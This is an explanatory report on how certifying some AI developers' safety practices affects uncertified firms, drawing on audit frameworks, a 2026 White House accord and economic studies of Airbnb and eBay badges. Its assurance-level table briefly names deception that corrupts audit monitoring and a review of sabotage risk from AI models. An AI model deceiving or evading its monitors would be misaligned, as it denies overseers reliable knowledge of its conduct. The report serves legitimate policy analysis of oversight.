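# Spillover effects of third-party certification of AI developers' safety practices

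## What certification of AI developers is and which firms it leaves out

In third-party certification, an independent body states that a firm, or something it makes, meets a given standard. Examples include the Underwriters Laboratories safety mark on electrical goods and the ISO 9001 certificate for quality management, which many manufacturers require of their suppliers. Researchers, standards bodies and governments have proposed certification for artificial intelligence, and in particular for AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train large general-purpose models. A developer's safety certificate would cover, for example, how it tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and how well it protects the model from theft.

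Certification may change the firms without a certificate as well as those with one. An uncertified developer might improve its safety work to catch up, or cut it to compete on price. It might lose cautious customers, or gain customers who find the certified products too restricted. These effects on uncertified firms are the spillovers of certification. An accident at an uncertified developer can hurt the public as badly as one at a certified developer, so a scheme that makes its members safer could still leave the public worse off.

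### The parts of a scheme

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), an early systematic account of certification for AI, draws on management research about older schemes. It describes four roles: an applicant controls the thing up for certification, an assessor examines it, a certifier grants or refuses the certificate, and an audience relies on the result. One body can fill two roles. In the paper's example, a corporation builds an AI system, a consulting firm assesses it, and a government agency certifies it for the benefit of consumers. The paper also counts self-certification, where the applicant certifies itself, and notes the obvious conflict of interest.

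The certifier needs a standard, which lists what the applicant must do or achieve, and a threshold for passing. A standard can require outcomes, such as a model that resists a set share of attempts to misuse it, or procedures, such as having a named officer sign off each release. The scope defines which products, teams or sites the certificate covers. To gather evidence, an assessor can read the applicant's paperwork or run its own tests. Cihon and colleagues favour the tests, since an applicant that supplies all the evidence can mislead the assessor.

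Every certificate also needs a period of validity, which is hard to set for AI developers because they constantly change their models, filters and tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper, led by the auditing institute AVERI with contributors from more than twenty other organisations, proposes matching the interval between reviews to the pace of change: a deep review of governance once or twice a year, another review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the live service. A finding would lapse automatically once an assumption behind it stopped holding.

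The last part of certification is the power to withdraw the certificate. Cihon and colleagues report from the management literature that failure has to hurt an applicant's reputation or sales, or applicants will adopt the criteria formally without changing their practices. A firm that cannot lose its certificate has little reason to keep meeting the standard after the assessment.

### The information problem

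Certification exists because a firm knows things about its product that outsiders do not. Cihon and colleagues divide the resulting difficulties into a selection problem, which is identifying a good supplier, and a monitoring problem, which is checking that the supplier still does what it agreed to do. They also distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect a "credence attribute", such as whether a system treats different groups of people fairly, only through many observations or at great expense. They cannot detect a "Potemkin attribute" however long they look, because the evidence is inside the firm. Examples include how thoroughly a developer tested its model before release and how secure its systems are. Much of what a safety certificate for a developer would cover is of this second kind, so tests by ordinary users cannot replace it.

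The commercial consequence is adverse selection, in which quality that buyers cannot see goes unrewarded and so tends to disappear. Brundage and colleagues write that responsible AI developers pay for their precautions while less careful ones make similar claims at lower cost. A credible certificate would let buyers identify the more careful developers and pay more for their products.

Certification has to be accurate to show which firms meet a standard. A certifier can make a false positive error by certifying a firm that misses the standard, or a false negative error by rejecting one that meets it. Cihon and colleagues add a second kind of failure, in which every certified firm meets the criteria but the criteria don't produce the result the scheme's designers wanted. For instance, a rule requiring a particular dataset could keep developers using it after better data had appeared. Accuracy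 depends on several factors, including who pays the certifier. Both kinds of failure also affect uncertified firms, because if a certificate is weak evidence of good safety practices, the lack of one is also weak evidence of bad practices.

### Audits, evaluations, ratings and licences

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation, verification and audit, terms that writers on AI policy use loosely. An evaluation measures or characterises some property of a model, a system or an organisation, such as how often a model can write working attack code. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines evidence to assure others that a firm's statements are accurate or that the firm meets the applicable standards.

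An audit can therefore end without anyone passing or failing. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion in which auditors report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such a finding is useful, but certification adds a yes-or-no decision against a threshold and a public status that the certifier can withdraw.

A rating puts firms on a scale, and firms usually do not have to apply for one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, has published letter grades for the safety practices of leading AI companies since 2024. Firms that do badly are graded too, so a missing grade does not imply what a missing voluntary certificate would. A licence is a government's permission to operate. Where the law requires one, a firm without it has to leave the market, so the question of how it competes hardly arises.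 The categories can overlap. The CE mark is compulsory for various products sold in the European Union, and some US state legislation would have the state license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to certify developers.

The difference between certifying a product and certifying a firm's practices matters for AI because a developer runs many systems at once, including internal research models, older versions and special builds for single customers. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor can be right about the system they examined and wrong about the company. The company may tightly control its flagship chatbot but not an internal model with wider permissions. It may also defend its public service well but protect its stored weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the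 public safeguards. Even an unchanged model can become riskier when the company connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter.

They conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of assessment. The safety argument for this is persuasive, but it makes certification more expensive, because auditors need staff interviews and confidential records as well as access to a model. Product certificates are cheaper, but a company with certified products can still do risky work that no certificate covers.

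### What exists in December 2026

No scheme yet certifies that a leading developer has reached a given level of safety. Three things come near it.

The first, a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The costs and dates below are their estimates from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

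| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What can still escape them | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; a limited set of internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; safety documents; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
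| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, records and relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

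The levels grade the audit rather than the firm, so an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer could easily mistake "AAL-2" for a sign of a safer company than "AAL-1". Practice also lagged behind the proposal. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, contracts were confidential, and a few developers accounted for most of the participation. One of the first audits that they would place at AAL-1 was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

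Management-system certificates, by contrast, are certificates in the full sense. In their 2021 survey, Cihon and colleagues found programmes and proposals for certifying AI systems, individuals and organisations, but none for certifying the management of a process, as ISO 9001 does for quality. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, filled that gap. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess the risks and impacts of its systems, assign responsibility, audit itself and keep improving. Independent certification bodies assess applicants, normally on a three-year cycle with yearly checks, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. In November 2024 Amazon's cloud business announced that it held one, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. The main weakness is that a firm can pass by managing its risks in an orderly way within a scope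 it proposed itself, and the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The certificate is therefore some evidence of orderly management but weak evidence that a frontier model is safe.

The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. President Trump signed the accord with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now owned by SpaceX). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies are to run internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, keep an internal team that checks those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

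Reports differ on what the outside auditor is supposed to assess. According to Mascellino, and to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditor assesses whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The first task is an audit of a company's practices, and the second is closer to a model evaluation.

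The accord originally set no deadlines. The White House announced some after a meeting on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each signatory is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

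The accord has companies hire auditors, but it is not yet a certification scheme, because no firm has to pass an assessment and no body issues a certificate that a firm could lose. The standards due in January are the companies' own internal ones, so six firms could have six different standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord could still become a certification scheme, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of writing the four steps into law.

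### The developers outside

Even so, some firms are already outside the accord, and any later scheme will also leave some out. A firm may be uncertified because it failed an assessment, never applied, or had no way to apply. No assessment of frontier safety exists yet, so the firms now outside the accord are there for reasons other than failing one.

Some large firms could join but have not. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos both attended the White House lunch at which the chief executives agreed the accord, but neither company signed, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. An observer cannot tell from a missing signature alone whether a firm has weak safety practices or dislikes the terms. Cihon and colleagues note that when an assessment is onerous, firms that meet the criteria may decline to take part. A firm can also be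 outside one scheme and inside another, as Amazon is, since it did not sign the accord but its cloud business has the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Firms like these have the resources to get a certificate if customers began to ask for one, which makes them the group most likely to improve under pressure, although they are also large enough to ignore it.

Money and staff are the obstacle for small developers. At the estimated price, an AAL-1 audit would take 6 to 12 per cent of a year's revenue from a company that earns $5 million, but only about 0.01 per cent from one that earns $5 billion. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which firms with higher revenues adopted certification more substantively because they had the resources to meet the criteria. Many small firms are also excluded by definition, because Brundage and colleagues leave out developers whose systems are more than a year behind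 the best and companies that build products on other firms' models without significantly extending those models' capabilities. An uncertified firm may still be careful, but when a rival has a certificate, it has to persuade buyers in some other way or sell to those who do not ask for one.

Standard certification suits open-weight developers poorly, because they publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Brundage and colleagues designed their framework for closed models and say that only part of it carries over. Outsiders can examine an open model directly, without the developer's permission. But users can also strip out its safeguards or retrain it, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with their copies. Withdrawing a certificate also has much less effect, because those copies stay in use. Outside review is still possible at release, and OpenAI had third parties review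 its safety work for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, but what happens afterwards is hard to certify. People whom certified firms refuse to serve, or whose activities they refuse to support, may therefore be able to use an open model instead, even if its developer objects.

Law and politics keep out developers in other countries. The accord is between an American president and six American companies. A foreign firm that wanted an equivalent audit from an American body would have to show it confidential records, and Brundage and colleagues mention that export controls can restrict which information foreign nationals may see. They reserve their highest level, AAL-4, which they judge infeasible today, partly for cases like verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. DeepSeek is out of reach both because it is Chinese and because it publishes its weights, and pressure from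 American buyers or courts will affect it far less than it would affect Microsoft.

Brundage and colleagues expect that when only some developers accept audits, those that pass rigorous ones should gain a competitive advantage, which would draw others in. But because audits always cost something, they also think selective participation could put responsible firms at a disadvantage and leave the public exposed to the least safe developers. Uncertified firms could therefore either lose business until they improve or gain business because they haven't. Whether certifying some developers makes AI as a whole safer depends on what happens to these firms, and on whether it is the same for Microsoft, a start-up and DeepSeek.

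## What counts as a spillover and how it differs from selection

A spillover is a change in one AI developer's safety practices caused by other developers' certificates. An uncertified developer may have weaker practices than its certified rivals because of a spillover, or because of selection, meaning that the difference existed before the scheme began and the developer would never have passed. Both look the same in a table of scores, so separating them requires estimating how the developer would have scored in a market without certificates.

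### Definitions

Let Y(c, s) be a firm's outcome, such as its score out of 100 on a safety assessment. Here c is 1 if the firm is certified and 0 if it is not, and s is coverage, the share of the market (by use or sales) that certified firms hold. Y(0, 0.4) is then an uncertified firm's score when certified firms hold 40 per cent of the market, and Y(0, 0) is the score the same firm would have if there were no certification.

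- The **direct effect** is Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), the difference a firm's own certificate makes at a given coverage.
- The **spillover** is Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0), the difference other firms' certificates make to a firm without one.
- The **market-wide effect** is s × (direct effect) + spillover, if firms are otherwise alike and keep their market shares.

The spillover has full weight in the last formula because rivals' certificates would have affected a certified firm even if it had remained uncertified. Its total gain, Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0), is the direct effect plus the spillover.

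Epidemiologists draw the same distinctions, because a vaccine can also protect people who do not take it. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, describes two populations, one where some people have had a vaccine and one where nobody has. Comparing the unvaccinated people in the two populations gives the indirect effect, which corresponds to the spillover. Comparing the average outcomes of the two populations gives the overall effect, which corresponds to the market-wide effect. A second population is hard to find for AI developers, because they sell into something close to a single world market.

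The notation also simplifies by assuming that the amount of coverage matters but not which firms provide it. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Vazquez-Bare, 2017) uses almost the same notation and calls this assumption exchangeability. Vazquez-Bare finds it reasonable for vaccines in a classroom, where all the pupils share the same air, and less so for news spreading through a village, where some people have more influence than others. AI looks more like the village, because one leading developer with 20 per cent of the market, whose methods everyone studies, could affect its rivals more than a dozen small firms with the same combined share.

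### Practices, sales and harm

The sign of a spillover can depend on which outcome Y stands for. Y could be a firm's safety practices, such as testing models before release, or its sales and prices, which depend on how buyers respond. It could also be the harm the firm causes, which often depends on both practices and sales because it is the risk of each use multiplied by the amount of use.

Suppose an uncertified developer improves its filters, so that each use is 10 per cent less likely to cause harm. It also takes on customers whom certified rivals have turned away, and its total use grows by half. Expected harm rises by 35 per cent (0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35), even though its safety practices have improved. Some harms don't depend on sales. A thief who steals a dangerous model's weights can do as much damage with them whether the developer had a thousand customers or a million.

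A label can lower the price of an unlabelled product even when its maker's practices stay the same. *On the Economics of Labels* (Bonroy and Constantatos, 2014) reviews economic models in which buyers who cannot tell products apart may expect average quality from all of them. A label splits that market into high-quality and low-quality parts. Buyers then expect only the lower quality from the unlabelled product and will pay less for it, so its maker loses revenue.

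### Why comparing the two groups misleads

Comparing certified with uncertified firms after a scheme has run for a while can understate its effect, because the uncertified firms may also have improved in response to it. Suppose ten firms of equal size all score 50. Four get certificates and rise to 70, and the other six rise to 60 because they fear losing customers. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 10 points, but the certified firms gained 20, and the market average rose by 14, from 50 to 64.

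Suppose instead that the other six compete on price, cut their safety work, and fall to 45. The certified firms still gain 20 points.

| | Uncertified firms rise to 60 | Uncertified firms fall to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups (direct effect) | 10 | 25 |
| Spillover | +10 | −5 |
| Gain of the certified firms | 20 | 20 |
| Gain of the market average | 14 | 5 |

Comparing the groups makes the scheme look better in the case where it did less good. The gap between them measures only what a firm's own certificate adds when certified firms already hold 40 per cent of the market. That is useful to a firm deciding whether to apply, but a government deciding whether to support the scheme needs the bottom row.

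Even the bottom row is calculated as if customers do not switch between firms. If the scores are 70 and 45 but the certified firms' share of use drops from 40 to 15 per cent, the average weighted by use is 48.75, which is lower than before the scheme. With these scores, the average is below its earlier level whenever the certified firms' share is under 20 per cent.

An evaluator who treats the gap as the whole effect must assume that one firm's certificate does not affect another firm's outcome. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference between units". *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) cites Cox (1958) for the concept of interference and notes that its absence is part of what Rubin called the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). In the notation above, no interference means that Y(0, s) equals Y(0, 0) at every level of coverage. Firms that compete for the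 same customers are unlikely to satisfy this assumption.

Randomisation doesn't solve this problem. If a lottery decided which firms got certificates, there would be no systematic selection, but the winners and losers would still compete. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) analyses experiments in large markets where participants affect each other through prices. An ordinary randomised trial recovers the direct effect at the prevailing prices but misses the indirect effect of price changes. A policymaker needs both to predict what would happen if everyone received the treatment.

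The error can be large in practice. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a fee increase on the rental site Airbnb. The researchers assigned the fee listing by listing in some places and, at the same time, to whole clusters of similar listings in others, so that close competitors mostly faced the same fee. When only one listing becomes more expensive, some guests book a similar one nearby. The comparison then counts the lost booking twice, as a loss for one group and a gain for the other. At least 20 per cent of the effect measured by assigning the fee listing by listing came from interference. An earlier version, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), mentions that hosts may also copy each other's prices, which would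 spread the effect even if no guest changed plans.

Interference can also hide an effect. Vazquez-Bare reanalysed an experiment in Bogotá that paid families if a child attended school regularly. In 168 households with three registered children, attendance differed by only 0.6 percentage points between children in the programme and children outside it. But enrolling one child raised that child's attendance by about 16 points and that of siblings outside the programme by about 14. Once a family had one child enrolled, enrolling another added almost nothing. The direct effect therefore depended on how many siblings were already in the programme, just as the value of a certificate may depend on coverage.

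Frontier AI has few large firms, which makes the problem worse. Demiroglu (2026), in *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?*, simulated markets of four to eight firms, where the true effects are known. Half the firms received a subsidy for each unit they produced. They expanded, the market price fell, and the other firms lost profit. With four firms, the subsidised ones gained 101.5 units of profit and the others lost 50, a gap of 151.5. Subsidising all four would have raised profits by only 45.6 per firm, because none would have had an advantage. The simulated firms are simple learning programs, so the sizes of these effects do not apply to AI. But a certificate that helps a developer mainly by making it stand out would also lose much of its value once every rival had one.

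Demiroglu also found that the gap overstated the direct effect, by about 22 per cent with four firms and 13 per cent with eight. This may be because a treated firm has one fewer treated rival than an untreated firm, though the simulation did not test this. In the ten-firm example, each certified firm has three certified rivals and each uncertified firm has four, so the two groups face slightly different coverage.

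Spillovers to non-members can make a scheme look ineffective, as a US Environmental Protection Agency programme illustrates. The programme encouraged coal-fired power plants to sell their ash, for example to concrete makers, instead of dumping it. Companies joined by sending in a postcard, so membership certified nothing. Lange (2008), in *Evaluating Voluntary Programs with Spillovers*, found that members had not increased their reuse of fly ash significantly more than non-members. By the usual test, which compares the two groups, the programme failed. But both groups had increased their reuse, and the programme had also recruited companies that buy ash, which could buy from any nearby plant, member or not. Lange therefore compared non-member plants in states with at least five such buyers to those in states with one or none. Reuse grew more where there were more buyers, significantly so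 in two of three statistical models. The comparison covered only ten states, so something else about those states could explain the result.

Improvement in both groups is not enough to show a spillover. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, found equal improvement in plantations with and without a link to a no-deforestation pledge, and attributed it to economic and policy conditions that affected both. Lange's study has additional evidence of a spillover, because non-members changed more where they had more contact with the programme. An evaluator of AI certification would need similar evidence.

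### Selection, and averages that move by themselves

Real firms rarely start out equal, as the firms in the first example did. Among the power plants Lange studied, those of founding members reused an average of 26 per cent of their fly ash between 1996 and 2005, compared with 36 per cent for non-members and 40 per cent for late joiners. According to Lange, companies that had trouble selling their ash started the programme, and the industry's leaders joined later. Membership would therefore look harmful if founding members were compared with non-members, but useful if late joiners were. In Demiroglu's simulations, strong selection made the simple difference between groups overstate the direct effect by 42 to 85 per cent.

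Selection can also move a group's average when no firm has changed. Suppose ten firms of equal size score 1 through 10, and a certificate requires a score of at least 5. The six certified firms average 7.5 and the four uncertified firms 2.5. The certifier then raises the threshold to 8, much as eBay once did for its badge for good sellers, and the firms that score 5, 6 and 7 lose their certificates. They were the weakest certified firms and are now the strongest uncertified ones, so the certified average rises to 9 and the uncertified average to 4.

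An evaluator who tracked the average score of uncertified firms would report a spillover of 1.5 points, even though no firm's score has changed and the market average is still 5.5. The gap between certified and uncertified firms is 5 points under both thresholds, and selection explains all of it.

Both averages can also fall when a firm improves. If the threshold stays at 5 and the only change is that the firm scoring 4 improves to 5 and gets a certificate, the certified average falls from 7.5 to about 7.1 and the uncertified average from 2.5 to 2. Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by sorting firms into groups before the change and following the same firms afterwards.

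### Hard cases

A start-up might write a safety policy and hire a security team because it expects to need a certificate, then never apply because the assessment costs too much. Its improvement is not a direct effect, since it has no certificate. If it improved before any rival was certified, when coverage was still zero, the formula would show no spillover either. The best solution is to define Y(0, 0) as the outcome in a market with no scheme, rather than in one with a scheme that nobody has joined yet. The improvement then counts as a spillover in a slightly wider sense, since the prospect of certification caused it. *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects* (Zhou, Bi and Segerson, 2020) draws a similar line between the effect of taking part in a programme and the effect of the programme itself. It studied the 33/50 Program, a voluntary American scheme to cut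 toxic releases, and found that ignoring spillovers led to a significant underestimate of the scheme's impact.

If a certified firm's certificate doesn't cover one of its subsidiaries, any change the certificate causes there is formally a spillover. It differs from a spillover onto a rival, though, because the same managers control both units and could move a risky project from the certified one to the other. Evaluators should report such changes separately and add up the harm for the company as a whole. Lange avoided the problem by counting every plant of a member company as a member.

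Commercial ties, such as a start-up building its product on a certified developer's model, raise a similar question. The choice of tie can matter a great deal. Stigler and colleagues classified plantations both by who owned the mills they supplied and by who bought from those mills, and the two methods agreed for only 48 per cent of plantations.

Even a voluntary label can push products off the market because, as Bonroy and Constantatos note, the costs of certification can make some qualities disappear. If a developer closes because its customers have left for certified rivals, the closure is a spillover. The developer's sales fall to zero, and so does most of the harm it causes, unless copies of its open-weight models remain in use. Its practices can no longer be measured, but dropping it from the data would distort the result. In the example with a threshold of 5, if the firm that scores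 1 closes, the uncertified average rises from 2.5 to 3 even though no firm has improved. Evaluators should therefore count closures separately.

### Routes

Spillovers can reach an uncertified firm by several routes. The directions in the table come from reasoning about each route, not from measurements among AI developers.

| Route | What happens | Firm's practices | Its sales and prices | Harm it causes |
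|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast effect | Buyers rate the firm lower because certified firms now stand beside it | Better or worse | Down | Up or down |
| Competition on quality | The firm improves to catch up, or gives up on careful buyers and competes on price | Better or worse | Up or down | Up or down |
| Racing | The firm hurries to overtake rivals busy with assessments, or slows down with them | Better or worse | Up or down | Up or down |
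| Displacement | Customers or risky projects leave certified firms for this one | Same or worse | Up | Up |
| Demands from others | Buyers, auditors, insurers or courts apply the standard to firms without a certificate | Better | Up or down | Usually down |
| Shared reputation | Certificates raise trust in the whole industry, or a scandal at a certified firm lowers it | Better or worse | Up or down | Up or down |
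| Shared knowledge | Safety methods developed for certification become public | Better | Little change | Usually down |

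## What buyers conclude about a firm without a certificate

A missing certificate gives buyers some reason to doubt a firm's product if the firm could easily have proved that the product was good. Economic theory offers a way to calculate how strong that doubt should be, and studies of Airbnb and eBay have measured what happened to sellers without a badge when each platform changed its badge scheme.

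### The unravelling argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers published in 1981, that buyers should assume the worst about a firm that keeps quiet about its quality. The argument needs five premises:

1. Each firm knows the quality of its own product, and buyers do not.
2. A firm can prove its quality at no cost and cannot fake the proof.
3. Buyers know that every firm can do this, and they notice when one does not.
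4. Buyers will pay more for a product that they expect to be better.
5. Each firm wants the highest price it can get.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay one dollar per point of expected quality. If no firm proves its quality, buyers expect the average and pay $50 for every product. Any firm above 50 would then gain from proof. A firm at 90, for example, could get $90. Once these firms come forward, the silent ones range from 0 to 50, so buyers pay them only $25. Firms above 25 now gain from proof, and when they provide it, the price for the rest falls to $12.50. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't require a disclosure law, because each firm that comes forward lowers the price buyers will pay the firms that stay silent, which gives the best of those firms a reason to disclose too.

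If proof costs something, the process stops early. Suppose a certificate costs 10 and all firms above some quality t buy one. Buyers then value the others at t/2, halfway between 0 and t. A firm of quality t must do equally well with or without a certificate, so t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20. Firms above 20 certify, and buyers value the rest at 10 instead of 50.

Many certified firms also lose out. A firm of quality 45 received 50 when nobody could certify. It now receives 35, which is 45 less the fee of 10. Its own certificate gains it 25, since it would get only 10 without one, but other firms' certificates cost it 40 by reducing what an uncertified firm receives from 50 to 10. Every firm below 60 is worse off than before the scheme, including half of the certified firms. High take-up therefore does not show that certified firms are better off with the scheme than without it.

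Creane, Jeitschko and Sim point out that costly certification lowers the average quality of uncertified goods, and that this can push some high-quality producers out of the market. Suppose the product in the example costs 15 to make. A firm of quality 22 would have only 12 left after paying for a certificate, and the uncertified price would not cover its costs either. It would close, even though buyers value its product at more than it costs to make.

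### What stops unravelling

Few real markets unravel completely, because some of the premises usually fail. The simplest reason is that firms must pay for certificates. In the example, buyers value an uncertified product at exactly the fee, for any fee up to 50, at which point no firm finds a certificate worth buying. A firm without a certificate therefore looks worst when certificates are cheap, because the fee is then a poor excuse for not having one.

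Some buyers also don't notice when a firm lacks a certificate. Suppose half of all buyers still expect 50 from any firm without one, and the price is the average of what the two halves would pay. Then only firms above about 47 certify, and the rest sell for about 37 instead of 10. Firms of middling quality can go without a certificate because the inattentive buyers don't lower their expectations.

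The third obstacle is eligibility. If half the firms, good and bad alike, cannot apply and buyers cannot tell which ones, buyers value an uncertified product at about 42. Only eligible firms whose products are worth more than about 52 then certify. The other eligible firms do better without a certificate, because buyers cannot tell them from firms that could not apply.

### Introducing a certificate and raising its threshold

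The certificates discussed so far reveal a firm's exact quality. Most real certificates are pass/fail, so buyers learn only whether a firm is above or below the threshold. Suppose every firm that meets the threshold gets a certificate and no firm changes its quality. With a threshold of 40, the uncertified firms range in quality from 0 to 40, and buyers value them at 20. If the certifier raises the threshold to 70, the uncertified firms range from 0 to 70, and buyers value them at 35.

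| Quality of the firm | Price with no certificate | Price with a threshold of 40 | Price with a threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| 60 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| 80 | 50 | 70 | 85 |

Introducing the certificate cuts the price of the firm of quality 30 by more than half, and making the certificate harder to get restores half of that loss. The averages move for the same reason as in the earlier example of ten firms, but here buyers act on them, so they affect what a firm earns. A higher threshold hurts the firm in the middle most, because it loses its certificate and buyers then group it with much worse firms.

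Errors by the certifier also narrow the difference between the two groups. Suppose it fails one in five firms that should pass and passes one in five that should fail. At a threshold of 40, uncertified firms are then worth about 34 instead of 20, and certified ones about 63 instead of 70. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, describe the same narrowing in a model of two competing sellers. They also describe an opposite effect, in which errors can separate two sellers of similar quality because one happens to pass and the other happens to fail.

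### Airbnb Plus

In February 2018 Airbnb began to inspect homes and award a "Plus" badge to those that passed a 100-point inspection. Hosts also paid $149 and needed high ratings from guests and no cancellations in the past year. Airbnb is independent of the hosts but earns money from their bookings, so it is a less neutral certifier than an outside body would be.

*When Certification Backfires* compares uncertified homes in Los Angeles, where Airbnb launched the programme, with those in San Diego, where it did not. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in revenue in San Diego from the change in Los Angeles to remove any effects that were equal in both cities. Uncertified homes in Los Angeles lost revenue. The paper attributes this to a contrast effect, in which inspected homes made guests more aware of how little they knew about the others. Guests then judged the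 uninspected homes less favourably, even though those homes had not changed.

A buyer who compares an uncertified firm with a certified one might think less of the uncertified firm even if it had no way to apply, because the certified firm is a reminder of what could go wrong. This reaction differs somewhat from the reasoning behind unravelling, since the buyers Grossman and Milgrom described would not hold the missing certificate against a firm that was unable to apply.

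The loss was smaller when guests had other signals of quality, when the home was harder to compare directly with certified ones, and when the home was harder to replace with something outside Airbnb.

Kim (2021), in *Role of Reputation Mechanisms for Quality Assurance in a Sharing Economy Platform*, estimated the effect in eight other cities, including Seattle, Sydney and Mexico City, using data on nearly 50,000 homes from the second half of 2018. Kim compared uncertified homes that had a Plus home within two kilometres with similar homes that had none nearby but did have neighbours likely, according to a statistical model, to earn the badge. Uncertified homes were booked for an average of 56% of the next 30 days, and having a Plus home nearby lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points.

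Kim describes this as a 1.5 per cent fall, which would cost the average home about $670 a year. But the regression uses the booking rate itself, so the result is better read as a fall of 1.5 percentage points, or 2.7 per cent of the average rate, which would cost nearly $1,200 a year. The evidence is thin on either reading, because the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level and Kim could no longer distinguish the fall from zero by the fourth week.

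Kim's results for certified homes fit the idea that other signals matter. The badge raised their booking rate by 7.6 points on average. The gain was 11.2 points for cheaper homes whose hosts lacked "Superhost" status, Airbnb's existing mark for reliable hosts. It was small and not statistically significant for expensive homes whose hosts had that status, presumably because guests already trusted them.

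Other accounts of Airbnb Plus report no loss. According to *Quality Differentiation and Matching Performance in Peer-to-Peer Markets* (2024), booked nights rose by about 16 per cent after the launch in several American cities. Regular homes gained bookings too, which the paper attributes to easier searching and competitive prices. Airbnb told hosts that the programme "has not had an effect on other listings to date", although it had an interest in reassuring them.

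The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A home can take more bookings at a lower price and still lose revenue, so a gain in bookings is compatible with the loss of revenue in Los Angeles. Kim's method compares homes within the same city and week, so it would miss a gain shared by the whole city. The Los Angeles study could detect such a gain, but it relies on only two cities, and other events in either one could distort the result. A contrast effect on Airbnb is plausible, but its size is uncertain and it may not last.

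### eBay's harder badge

eBay already had a badge and made it harder to get. Its "Powerseller" badge went to sellers with enough sales and good ratings. In September 2009 the company replaced it with a "Top Rated Seller" badge, which also required low rates of complaints and poor ratings. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

*Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, explains why making a badge harder to get should have helped sellers who had never had one. Lacking a badge that is easy to get is a sign of very poor quality. That sign weakens as the badge becomes harder to get, because many decent sellers lack it too.

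*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) tested this across about 400 product subcategories on eBay, such as digital cameras and lamps. The new rules were the same everywhere, but the share of badge holders who stood to lose their badge ranged from under 10 per cent in some subcategories to as much as half in others. Comparing the more affected subcategories with the less affected ones helped to separate the effect of the new badge from general trends on the site.

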